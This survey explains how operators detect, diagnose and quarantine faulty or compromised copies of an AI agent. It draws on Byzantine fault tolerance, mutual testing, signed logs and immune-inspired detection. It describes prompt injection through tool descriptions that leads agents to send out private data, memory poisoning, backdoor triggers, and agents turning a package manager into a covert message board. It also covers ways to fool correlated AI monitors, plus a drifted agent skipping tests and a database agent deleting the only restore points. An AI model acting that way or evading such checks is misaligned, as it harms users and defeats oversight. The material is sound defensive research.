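# Detecting and quarantining degraded or compromised copies of one AI agent

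## How copies of one AI agent come to differ

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, chooses an action such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result, and continues until it reports that the task is finished. A model is stored as a large file of numbers, so an operator can start many agents from the same file at once. Each running agent is called a copy, or instance, and all the copies of one model that an operator runs at the same time are a fleet. Most copies do what the operator wants, but a few may not, because a server is faulty, an attacker has slipped instructions into the text they read, or their behaviour has shifted over a long run. The operator then has to find those copies, cut them off and replace them. How well that works depends mostly on whether the fault is in a few copies or in all of them.

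Fleets are now too large for people to watch every copy. In September 2026, OpenAI put agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The group that solved it had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents sent 2.7 million messages in the 88 hours between the first launch and the proof, or more than eight a second. Shorter jobs use large fleets too. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a search through data from millions of brain cells, which used 1,946 agents according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026).

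### What a copy consists of

People often speak of copies as if they were identical. Only some of their parts are.

| Part | What it is | Same across a fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to text | Yes, except during a change of version |
| Serving hardware and software | The chips that run the model and the programs that route requests to them | Often not |
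| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions, which come before everything else the copy reads | Usually the same for copies in the same role |
| Context | The text a copy has in view: instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output | No |
| Memory | Notes and records outside the context, which a copy can look up later | Private to one copy, or common to several |
| Tools | Programs a copy can call, such as a browser or a database | Depends on the role |
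| Credentials | Passwords and keys that let a copy act on other systems | Depends on the role |

Even the first row has exceptions. Partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of the model, and such a switch can leave two sets of weights running at the same time for a while. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025), so two users of the same model may get answers from different kinds of chip.

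Operators also make copies differ on purpose. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from a November event where Clement Pang described Intent, an open-source system for running many agents. Pang organises agents like the staff of a company, with a separate system prompt for each speciality. In one arrangement, one agent questions the user and drafts a specification while another only criticises the draft. Pang also found that differences in context can help, because code reviewers with no knowledge of the earlier discussion regularly spotted an option that the original agent had never considered.

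Copies can also differ by chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the serving software usually draws one at random. Two copies with identical parts can therefore give different answers to the same question, and one answer can be wrong even though neither copy is broken. Anthropic describes a researcher and her team who asked several research agents, including Claude and GPT, to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models did not consistently reach the accuracy that a reliable dataset needs. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave the agents a deterministic tool, which returns the same result for the same request. Any test for faulty copies has to allow for this ordinary variation, or it will produce false positives (healthy copies flagged as faulty).

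### How a copy goes wrong

A degraded copy is one whose output has worsened because of a fault in hardware, software or configuration. In August 2025, Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a much longer context. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that this affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to load balancing, which spreads work over machines, then raised the share to 16% at the worst hour. Some users got poor answers and others saw nothing unusual, so the complaints contradicted one another.

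A compromised copy acts on instructions or content that its operator did not authorise. The two best-known routes to compromise are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input, usually from the user, that gets a model to do something its training or its operator's rules forbid. Some jailbreaks need only one message, while others steer the model gradually over many turns. Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though its source has no right to give one. The injection is direct if a user types it to override the system prompt, and indirect if it reaches the copy through a web page, a file or a tool's output. In practice, the two terms often overlap. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these attacks to one weakness: a source with little authority can come to act like one with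 a lot.

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) ranks the authority an agent should recognize, with the developer first, then the operator, the user, and finally the environment, which covers everything the agent reads through its tools. In practice, most agents give text from the environment far more weight than this ranking warrants. In one of Chu's examples, a malicious tool server hides instructions in its tool descriptions. A copy reads a description to learn how to use the tool, follows the hidden instructions as well, and sends private data to the attacker.

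Poisoned memory can change a copy's behavior long after the attack. A copy finds a doctored document during a routine web search and saves something from it in long-term memory. Weeks later, in a session on another subject, the copy retrieves the entry and acts on it. The first session appears to contain a normal memory write and the second a normal read, so an inspector who has only one of the sessions sees nothing wrong. The attacker may not need a document. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that plants false memories through ordinary queries alone, with a 98.2% success rate for the planting step.

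A drifted copy has moved away from its starting behaviour over a long run, without being attacked. Small deviations at each step of reasoning can add up to a large one, because a copy keeps reading its own earlier output. Suppose a copy decides on the first day of a programming job to skip one slow test, and writes that down. By the fourth day, skipping tests may appear in its notes as the rule. The change is gradual, and Chu concludes that only monitoring over hundreds of sessions can detect this kind of drift. Some operators try to prevent it. In Pang's system, an agent that has run for a long time can brief a fresh one and then retire, which avoids compressing an overgrown context into a summary.

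Copies can also damage each other. Jing and colleagues cite *Prompt Infection* (2024), in which Lee and Tiwari showed that one compromised agent could pass malicious instructions to others through ordinary messages. The agents in between don't have to misbehave visibly. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes cases where an attacker's text passes through honest specialist agents to one that has a powerful tool. Copies can also reach each other without an official message system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How three OpenAI agent collectives formed and fell over three months* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was training in May turned a shared package manager, a tool for distributing software, into a message board.

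Last, the fault may lie in the weights. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a trigger, a phrase or situation that sets off harmful behaviour. Until a copy meets the trigger, it behaves normally, possibly for thousands of sessions and through every test before release. Hubinger and colleagues, whose experiments Chu cites, found that standard safety training did not remove such triggers. Every copy of the model has the trigger, including any that an operator starts as a replacement.

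### Individual faults and shared faults

An individual fault makes a copy behave differently from its peers. If 9,999 copies handle a kind of task in much the same way and one handles it differently, that one is worth investigating, and the operator can notice it without knowing the right answer. A shared fault, which all or many copies have because they share weights, prompts, software or data, is harder to notice because the faulty copies agree with each other. Comparing more copies does not help, but the operator can compare them with a reference from outside the fleet, such as an earlier version of the agent, a task with a known answer, a different model or a person.

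On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to make replies less wordy. In combination with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt code quality, and Anthropic removed it on April 20. Every session with the new prompt had the same fault, so comparing those sessions with each other would have shown little. Anthropic's own tests missed this fault and two others from the same spring because, according to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, one bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and the tests were too narrow to register a 3% drop in quality. A user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm everything in that audit, but the method suits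 a shared fault because it compares the agent's behavior with its own past behavior.

Many real faults affect several copies but not all of them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a change on March 26 was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. An affected session looked normal beside other sessions that had been idle, but would have stood out beside fresh ones. An operator therefore has to compare copies in several groupings, such as chip type, software version, session age and documents read. The March 26 change was also one of three that reached different slices of traffic on different schedules, and their combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

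A single copy can also misbehave because of a weakness that all the copies share. When a jailbreak works on one copy, that copy behaves oddly, and comparing it with its peers reveals the difference. But the weakness is in the weights, so the same text will probably work on the other copies. The same is true of a planted trigger that only one copy has encountered so far. Removing the affected copy is still worth doing, but it leaves the rest of the fleet as exposed as before.

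Disagreements are easier to diagnose between copies of one model than in a mixed group of agents. Different models may disagree only because they were trained differently. If two copies with the same weights and system prompt persistently disagree on the same task, the cause must be the hardware, context, memory, tools or chance. This comparison only works if the copies have the same task. In the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI suggested to some groups of agents that they prove the fluid always stays smooth and to others that they prove it can break down, so healthy copies were pursuing opposite conclusions by design.

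The same uniformity is also the main danger. Yang and colleagues point out that shared models, prompts or sources of evidence can make agents' behaviour correlated, so that their agreement looks like more evidence than it is. Ten copies that approve a payment may be closer to one opinion than to ten. Uniformity also helps attackers, because a text that works against one copy needs little or no change to work against the others. In a mixed group, the attacker would have to get past several models with different weaknesses.

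### Four separate tasks

Dealing with a bad copy involves detecting that something is wrong, identifying which copy is responsible, isolating it, and restoring service. Succeeding at one step does not guarantee success at the next.

Operators can detect a problem long before they know its cause. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026, found them hard to tell from the normal variation in user feedback, and was still reverting changes on April 20. Detection also depends on where the operator looks. Chu shows formally that if an attack leaves no trace in the data a check reads, the check is equally likely to raise an alarm with or without the attack. This is close to true by definition, and many real attacks leave traces in more than one place. It still rules out relying on one kind of check, since a filter on incoming messages, for example, will not find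 a false entry already in memory.

Identification means finding the agent, message and step that caused the failure. The copy that does the damage may be only the last in a chain. For example, an honest agent with a powerful tool may act on a message that began with a compromised peer. Shutting down the honest agent would leave the source running, which is why Jing and colleagues argue that containment is difficult without diagnosis.

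Quarantining a copy means cutting it off from other copies, tools, credentials and shared storage while keeping its state for study. Timing matters because a quarantine that begins after the copy has sent money or deleted files limits further harm but does not undo the harm already done. It can also be hard to tell which agents belong to the group of copies, because some systems let agents start new ones during a run. An operator who quarantines one copy then has to find out which copies it started and what they inherited.

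How to restore service depends on the kind of fault. Moving the work to another server gets around a bad chip. Starting a fresh copy with an empty context corrects drift, provided the new copy does not take over the old one's notes. If the fault is in memory, a replacement that reads the same memory will go wrong in the same way, so the operator first has to find the false entries and anything other copies derived from them. Replacing copies does not fix a fault in the weights or the system prompt, so the operator has to go back to an earlier version or repair the current one. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic announced remedies that included gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for some time before wider release. During a partial rollout, only some copies have the change, so a fault that would have been common to the whole fleet shows up as a difference between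 two groups.

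## Theory: agreement and fault diagnosis among replicated machines

Engineers had to cope with a few bad machines among many good ones long before anyone ran fleets of agents. In the 1970s, the designers of SIFT, an aircraft control computer, needed several clocks to stay in step even if one was faulty. They wanted to prove the system was reliable, so they assumed nothing about how a faulty clock would behave. It might even show different times to different computers. A fault in which a component may behave arbitrarily and send different things to different peers was later named a Byzantine fault.

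*The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) describes two lines of research that developed almost separately. Work on agreement, which began with SIFT, looks for ways to keep a group's output correct despite faulty members (masking). Work on diagnosis tries to identify the faulty members. An operator who wants to quarantine a bad copy needs diagnosis, but this section covers the agreement results first because they set the limits on what a group can do by exchanging messages.

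### Why three machines cannot tolerate one liar

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved that three machines cannot cope with one faulty one. According to Lamport's note on the subject, people had generally assumed before 1980 that they could. The assumption sounds plausible because two good machines can outvote a bad one. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the result as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*.

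A commander and two lieutenants are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. One of the three may be a traitor. The commander sends an order to attack or to retreat, and the lieutenants tell each other what they received. A workable procedure has to meet two conditions. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent. The argument that no procedure can do this goes as follows:

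1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before and can't tell the two situations apart, so Lieutenant 1 attacks again.
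3. The same reasoning with the orders swapped applies to Lieutenant 2, who has an order to retreat and hears from Lieutenant 1 of an order to attack. Lieutenant 2 must retreat.
4. When the commander is the traitor, then, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which breaks the first condition.

Pease and colleagues proved that three machines fail even with an unlimited number of rounds of messages, because the faulty one can keep its false messages consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like the one above, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for the rigorous version.

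The limit for larger groups follows from the case of three. If a procedure let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of f generals. One traitor among the three would control only f of the 3f parts, so the procedure would let three generals cope with one traitor. Since that is impossible, a group of n machines can tolerate f Byzantine faults only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Tolerating one fault requires at least four machines, two faults require seven, and three require ten.

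### How four machines manage it

With four generals, one of them a traitor, two rounds of messages are enough. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two. Every lieutenant then has three reports of the order and goes with the majority, or with a default such as "retreat" if there is none. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal one still has two true reports against one false. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

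The procedure extends to f faults with f + 1 rounds, but the number of messages rises steeply. With n machines, the last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. That is 6 for four machines with one fault and 3,024 for ten machines with three. Tolerating only two faults in a fleet of 10,000 copies would take about a trillion. Later algorithms need far fewer messages, but it would still make more sense to run such a protocol in small groups of copies than across a whole fleet.

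Many systems use fewer machines by assuming that a machine can crash but never send anything false. Under this assumption, 2f + 1 machines are enough to tolerate f crashes, even on a network where nobody can tell a crashed machine from a slow one. Each decision needs the support of f + 1 machines, a majority. Any two majorities share at least one machine, which can accurately report the earlier decision when the next one is made. If a failing machine also reliably signals that it has stopped, Barborak and colleagues put the requirement at only f + 1, because one working machine is enough. The number of machines needed therefore depends on which kinds of failure the operator thinks are possible. The crash assumption does not fit a copy of an agent that follows an attacker's instructions, because that copy can send whatever the attacker wants.

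In 1999, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published practical Byzantine fault tolerance (PBFT), a protocol for ordinary network services such as file storage. To tolerate up to f faulty machines, the service runs on 3f + 1 replicas, which start in the same state and carry out the same requests in the same order. One replica, the primary, numbers each request and sends it to the others. The replicas then exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that they have the same request under the same number, and a replica moves on only when 2f + 1 agree. Any two groups of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, so they share at least one healthy replica, which will not confirm two different requests under one number. The client accepts an answer once f + 1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of those must be healthy. If the primary stalls, the other replicas replace it.

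### Agreement does not identify the faulty machine

These protocols keep the group's output correct, but they do not tell the operator which machine to remove. Pease and colleagues point out that their algorithm "need not reveal which processors are faulty". In the group of four, a lieutenant may receive an order to attack from the commander, a report of "attack" from one colleague and a report of "retreat" from the other. The colleague who reported "retreat" may be lying, or the commander may have sent him a different order. The lieutenant knows to attack in either case, but he cannot tell which of the two is the traitor. Similarly, a PBFT replica that returns a wrong answer loses the vote but stays in the group, and a change of primary may mean only that the old one had a slow connection.

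A hidden fault also reduces the number of further faults a system can tolerate. Four replicas with one permanently faulty member still give correct answers and look healthy from outside, but a second fault can break them. For that reason, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, present fault detection as a complement to masking, because an operator who finds and repairs faulty machines in time can keep their number below the limit.

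Masking also reduces the number of tasks a fleet can do at once, because all the machines in a group do the same job. If an operator split 10,000 copies into groups of four, the fleet could work on at most 2,500 tasks at a time. With diagnosis, every copy that passed its tests could work on a separate task. But Barborak and colleagues note that a diagnosis can be out of date as soon as it is complete. A machine may fail just after its test and produce bad results until the next one. Masking is therefore worth the lost capacity for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, while diagnosis suits work that another copy can redo.

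### Machines that test one another

The standard model of fault diagnosis predates the Byzantine generals problem. *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966; journal version 1967) describes a system of units that test each other, with each test resulting in a pass or a fail. A healthy tester is always right, but a faulty one may give either result, whatever the condition of the unit it tests. The task is to identify the faulty units from the test results alone, given that there are at most t of them.

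Suppose five copies, A to E, sit in a ring and each checks the next two. The operator assumes that at most two are faulty. In fact B and D are, but the operator sees only these verdicts:

| Tester | Verdicts |
|---|---|
| A | B fails, C passes |
| B | C fails, D passes |
| C | D fails, E passes |
| D | E fails, A fails |
| E | A passes, B fails |

Counting complaints does not settle it. B has two fails, but A, C, D and E each have one pass and one fail. The operator can get further by asking what would follow if a particular copy were faulty:

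1. Suppose A is faulty. E passed A, and a healthy tester would not pass a faulty copy, so E must be faulty too.
2. C passed E, so C must also be faulty. That makes three faulty copies, which is more than the limit allows. A is therefore healthy.
3. Since A is healthy, its verdicts are right: B is faulty and C is healthy.
4. Since C is healthy, its verdicts are right as well: D is faulty and E is healthy.

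B and D are the faulty copies, even though B vouched for D and the two of them accused every healthy copy between them.

Preparata and colleagues proved that finding all the faulty units in one round, when up to t may be faulty, requires at least 2t + 1 units. With only 2t, the system could split into two halves of t units, each passing its own members and failing every unit in the other half. The verdicts would then be the same whichever half was faulty. They also proved that each unit needs at least t testers. If a unit had fewer, all its testers might be faulty, and no reliable unit would have tested it. The ring of five meets both requirements exactly, with t = 2. Barborak and colleagues add that the two conditions are enough to guarantee a diagnosis whenever no two units test each other, as in this ring.

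The bound is lower than the 3f + 1 for Byzantine agreement because the model assumes that a central arbiter collects the verdicts and that healthy testers never make mistakes. The arbiter prevents a faulty unit from reporting different verdicts to different units.

One-round diagnosis takes at least n × t tests, which is a million for 10,000 copies with up to 100 faults. Preparata and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer tests per round for systems that can replace units as they go. Each round identifies at least one faulty unit, which the operator replaces before testing again. Suppose each of the five copies tests only the next one, E fails A, A fails B, and all the other verdicts are passes. A must be faulty, since otherwise E, D and C would all have to be. B may be faulty, or A may have failed it wrongly. Once the operator has replaced A, the new copy can test B again to find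 out. A ring like this can handle up to 100 faults if it has at least 2,602 copies, so the fleet of 10,000 would need only 10,000 tests per round. Fresh copies of an agent are easy to start, so the method looks attractive, although a fleet with many faults might need many rounds.

The approach has worked on real hardware. Barborak and colleagues describe a network of more than 100 workstations at Carnegie Mellon University, where machines triggered self-tests on their neighbours that involved reading from disk and doing some arithmetic. This simple test detected every processor fault over two years.

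It's much harder to write such a test for an agent. A workstation that can no longer do arithmetic fails an arithmetic test, but a copy with a false entry in its memory may pass every test that does not touch the entry. If healthy testers sometimes miss faults, the reasoning in the example fails at its first step, because E might have passed a faulty A. Testers with the same weights as the copy under test may also miss the same errors it does. Barborak and colleagues describe a variant of the model by Barsi, Grandoni and Maestrini in which a faulty unit always fails its test, even when the tester is faulty too, because two broken machines are unlikely to give matching wrong answers throughout a long test. Under that assumption, t + 2 units are enough to find t faults. But two copies with the same bad system prompt are likely to give matching wrong answers, so an operator who relied on this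 variant would miss the shared faults.

### Signed logs and replay

Lamport and colleagues showed that the generals can agree on an order despite any number of traitors if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. If a commander signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other, the lieutenants can exchange the signed orders and see that the commander is a traitor. Unlike a vote, the signatures also produce evidence against a particular machine.

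PeerReview, the system that Haeberlen and colleagues built, turns this into a general method. They tried it on a network file system, an email system and a system for distributing data to many receivers. It works in four steps:

1. Every machine keeps a log of all the messages it sends and receives. Each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would change every later hash.
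2. With each message, the sender includes a signed copy of its latest hash, and the receiver returns one with its acknowledgement. Each side now has proof that the other has logged the message.
3. Each machine has a small group of other machines as its witnesses. They collect the signed hashes and check that all of them fit into a single log. A machine that keeps one log for some peers and another for the rest gives itself away here.
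4. The witnesses start a correct version of the machine's software from a saved state, feed it the inputs in the log and compare its outputs with the recorded ones. If they differ, the log and the signed hash together prove the fault, and anyone can check the proof.

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the third and fourth steps with a server that has 10 units of storage to give out. It grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another. Each client sees a normal reply, and only someone with both records can see that the server has promised 13 units. PeerReview detects the overpromise without a vote. It works as long as each faulty machine has at least one healthy witness, even if fewer than two-thirds of the machines are healthy.

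To guarantee that every machine has at least one non-faulty witness, each machine needs more witnesses than there could be faulty machines. Haeberlen and colleagues put the practical limit for systems with this guarantee at hundreds of machines. For 10,000 machines of which up to a tenth are faulty, the guarantee would take about a thousand witnesses per machine. Haeberlen and colleagues' formula gives six if the operator accepts a 1% chance that some machine ends up with only faulty witnesses.

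Several kinds of fault leave no proof. PeerReview can detect a fault only if it affects a message that reaches a healthy machine, so it would miss an overheating chip that still gives correct results, or a message between two faulty machines that has no visible effect. It can't prove that a machine is deliberately ignoring messages, because the network may be slow. The other machines treat the silent one as suspect and can refuse to deal with it until it answers. A machine can also misreport the outside world. In the paper's example, a weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, and nothing in its log contradicts it. A machine can also defeat the purpose of the rules without breaking them. For example, a member of a storage-sharing scheme can offer no storage if zero is a permitted setting.

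The last gap, and the most serious for agents, is that replay compares a machine only with a correct version of its own software, which for an agent includes the model. Suppose a copy reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends private data to an attacker. A witness that replays the log feeds the same page to the same model, which may well send the data again. The two outputs then match, so there is no proof of a fault. The same happens with a drifted copy, whose odd behaviour follows from its own earlier notes. Replay is good at exposing degraded copies, where faulty hardware or altered software has produced an output that the proper setup would not. For a compromised copy, the log is useful mainly because it preserves the malicious text for someone else to find.

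PeerReview also detects faults after they occur. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that accountability alone is not enough when a fault has irreversible effects, such as when a cash machine pays out money.

### Assumptions that copies of one model break

These methods all assume some combination of known identities, deterministic behaviour, a limit on the number of faults, and faults that occur independently across machines. A fleet of agents built on one model can meet some of these assumptions much better than others.

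Known identities are the easiest to arrange, because the operator starts the copies and can give each one its own signing key. A copy that starts another must get a new key for it, since a shared key would make it impossible to tell which of them sent a message. PeerReview also requires identities to be permanent, because a machine caught misbehaving could otherwise come back under a new name. But a signature proves only which copy sent a message, and a copy following an attacker's instructions still has its own valid key.

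Deterministic behaviour is harder to get from AI agents. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting assumes that all healthy machines produce the same output from the same input. Two healthy copies of an agent may write different but correct programs for the same task, and a vote on the exact text would find no majority. An operator can avoid this by having copies vote on a narrow question, such as whether a payment matches the invoice. For replay, the log has to include the random choices that went into each output, and the serving software has to compute exactly the same numbers the second time, which ordinary serving software does not guarantee.

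Even if replicas were perfectly deterministic, agreement protocols would only check that they do the same thing, and a separate check would be needed for whether the action is sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) illustrates this with a database agent that needs to free up disk space. The agent finds a folder called "active" among the backups, assumes it holds backups still in progress, and issues a command to delete its contents. The folder actually contains the only usable restore points. Because the command is valid and the agent has permission to run it, a protocol such as PBFT would ensure that every replica carried it out in the right order.

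The limit on the number of faults is an assumption the operator makes in advance. Past failure records offer some guidance for hardware faults, but setting the limit is mostly guesswork when there is an attacker. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, points out that an attacker who chooses what the machines read also chooses which of the machines the attack can reach will fail. If all four copies in a group read the same poisoned document, it makes little sense to assume that at most one will follow it.

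How much extra copies help depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of getting a certain kind of task wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than f out of 3f + 1 copies are wrong is about 5% for four copies, 1.3% for ten and roughly 1 in 8,000 for thirty-one. If the copies always make the same errors, the chance is 10% for any number of copies. Real copies of one model will be somewhere in between. He and Yu measure the correlation between the failures of each pair of checkers. Without good data, they treat checkers from the same model family as highly correlated, up to the extreme case where they always fail together. That seems the right default for a fleet, because its operator would otherwise be relying on a safety margin that may not exist.

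### Faults that strike together

Machines need not fail independently if the operator knows which ones are likely to fail together. In 2003, Flavio Junqueira and Keith Marzullo worked out how to reach agreement when failures are dependent. Instead of only limiting the number of failures to f, they described which machines could fail together. They defined a core as a group of machines that is certain to include at least one healthy member, but would lose that guarantee if any machine were removed. If any f machines can fail, every group of f + 1 is a core. If some machines share a weakness, a small, mixed group may contain a core when a larger group does not.

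Suppose an operator has five copies of an agent check a payment. Three run on Google's TPUs, one on an NVIDIA processor and one on Amazon's Trainium, and the operator expects a fault in at most one type of chip. A fault in the TPUs could make three of the five copies wrong, and a majority vote would then give the wrong answer. If the operator instead requires agreement between copies on at least two types of chip, only the two healthy copies qualify, because the three faulty ones all run on TPUs.

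Zanolini applies this way of thinking to monitors, the models, programs or people that check an agent's action before it runs. The starting point is a list of every set of monitors that could fail together. How much variety the list must leave depends on the check:

- If a correct verdict comes with evidence that anyone can verify, such as a proof that a program can check, one healthy monitor is enough. The only requirement is that no set on the list includes every monitor.
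- If the question has a definite answer, such as whether an amount matches an order, no two sets on the list may cover all the monitors between them.
- If healthy monitors can reasonably disagree, or the agent can show them different versions of the action, no three sets may do so.

The older bounds are special cases in which any f of n monitors can fail. A question with a definite answer then requires n > 2f, and the hardest kind of check requires n > 3f. The five copies on three types of chip can therefore settle whether a payment matches its invoice, but they could not cope with an agent that showed them different versions of the payment. Like three generals, three types of chip cannot tolerate one faulty member in that kind of check, so a fourth type would be necessary.

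Some failures cannot be handled by any vote threshold, even with weighted votes. Zanolini describes nine monitors in a grid, with three model families each reading three sources of evidence. A jailbreak that works on one family fools a row of three, and a poisoned source fools a column of three. An attacker with both can fool five of the nine, which is a majority. Giving some monitors more weight does not help. There are nine combinations of a row and a column, and each monitor belongs to five of them. Averaged over these combinations, the fooled monitors have five-ninths of the total weight and the healthy ones four-ninths, so no threshold can stop every fooled group and still let every healthy group through. A rule based on the grid can do both by approving an action only if the monitors in favour do not all fit inside one row and one column. The four healthy monitors always pass this test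 because they form a two-by-two block.

If all nine monitors were copies of one model, the grid would have a single row. A jailbreak that worked on one copy could then fool all nine, in which case no voting rule would help. A poisoned source would still fool only the copies that read it, so requiring approval from copies with at least two different sources would protect against that attack. The operator of a single-model fleet can create some independence by varying what the copies read and which chips they run on. To protect against a weakness in the weights, the operator needs a checker that does not share them, such as a different model, an ordinary program or a person.

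## Computer and robot systems modelled on the immune system

Machines that test one another need a standard for how a healthy machine would behave. Nobody can list every way an agent with an open-ended job could go wrong, so a test covers only the faults its author thought of. The immune system has a similar problem, because it has to fight infections the body has never encountered without attacking the body's own cells. In the 1990s, computer scientists began to copy some of its methods, first to detect computer viruses and break-ins and later to find faulty robots in a group.

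*Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) lists diversity and disposability among the features of the immune system worth copying. Agents built on one model are already disposable but have very little diversity.

### Negative selection

T cells, a type of white blood cell, have receptors that the body makes more or less at random. Some of these receptors would bind to the body's own proteins, and the thymus, an organ in the chest, destroys the cells that have them. The surviving cells respond to foreign material, even though the body had no samples of it to train them on.

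Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this process into an algorithm, now known as negative selection:

1. Collect strings of symbols that represent the normal state of the system, such as short pieces of a program file.
2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
3. Delete every candidate that matches a normal string.
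4. Keep comparing the remaining detectors with the system. If one of them ever matches, something has changed.

Exact matches between long strings are rare, so two strings count as matching if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions. Suppose r is 2 and the normal strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1000 agrees with 0000 in the last three positions, so the algorithm deletes it. The candidate 1101 never agrees with a normal string in two neighbouring positions, so it becomes a detector. If 0111 later changes to 0101, this detector matches the last three symbols and raises an alarm. If 0011 changes to 0010, this detector does not match, and only a different one could detect the change.

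For two random strings of length l, made from m possible symbols, the chance of a match is approximately

P ≈ m^(−r) × [(l − r)(m − 1)/m + 1]

A run of r matching symbols can begin at the first position, which accounts for the 1 in the brackets, or at any of the l − r later positions, just after a mismatch. For strings of 32 bits and r = 8, P is 13/256, or about 0.051.

One detector misses a random change with probability 1 − P, so N detectors all miss it with probability (1 − P)^N, which is close to e^(−PN). A miss rate of 10% therefore requires −ln(0.1)/P detectors, or about 45. A candidate survives the third step only if it matches none of the normal strings. With 100 normal strings, the chance of this is (1 − P)^100, or about 1 in 183, so the operator has to generate about 8,300 candidates to get 45 detectors.

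The number of detectors needed does not depend on the amount of data they protect, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with that amount. Finding the same 45 detectors would take about 1.5 million candidates with 200 normal strings. With 1,000, the formula gives about 2 × 10^24, but only 4.3 billion 32-bit strings exist, so almost certainly none of them would be a valid detector. With a stricter matching rule (r = 13), about 6,500 candidates are enough for 1,000 normal strings, but the operator then needs about 1,800 detectors and 40 times as many comparisons at every check.

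Forrest and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings. With 128 normal strings, they needed an average of 34,915 candidates to get 46 detectors. These detected the replacement of one string 84.3% of the time, compared with a theoretical prediction of 90.6%. A real virus called Timid was easier to detect because it alters many strings at once, and ten detectors found it in all 100 trials. A single altered instruction in a compiled program was harder to detect. With 50 detectors it was found 38% of the time, and with 100 detectors 76%.

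Because the candidate detectors are generated at random, each machine can have its own set, which Forrest and colleagues considered the main advantage of the method. If each machine has a one-in-two chance of missing a certain change, ten machines with independent detectors have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of all missing it. An attacker who evades one machine's detectors may also still be caught by another's. For a fleet of identical copies, this would be an easy way to vary the monitoring, although the copies themselves would stay equally vulnerable.

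Varying the detectors does not help against an attack made entirely of normal pieces, because the third step deletes every detector that could match it. Forrest and colleagues suggest cutting the data into pieces of a different length on each machine, so that an attack that looks normal on one machine looks strange on another. The same difficulty would arise if a compromised copy of an agent opened a customer's record and then sent an email, because healthy copies may do both all day.

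The most common criticism of negative selection is that it scales badly. *The Danger Theory and Its Application to Artificial Immune Systems* (Aickelin and Cayzer, 2002) cites Kim and Bentley's argument that, as a system grows, it becomes harder to find detectors that cover enough of the abnormal states with a reasonable amount of computation. The problem is worst for data with many dimensions, where the possible abnormal combinations vastly outnumber any practical set of detectors. Negative selection also needs normal behaviour to stay fairly stable, because otherwise a detector that was valid last month may match something that is normal today. It is therefore poorly suited to an agent's context, which can contain many thousands of words and changes at every step.

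### Sequences of system calls

A program's actions can be much more regular than the data it handles. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, studied system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. They recorded which calls normally followed which within a short window, and counted how often a new run departed from that record. In their small example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

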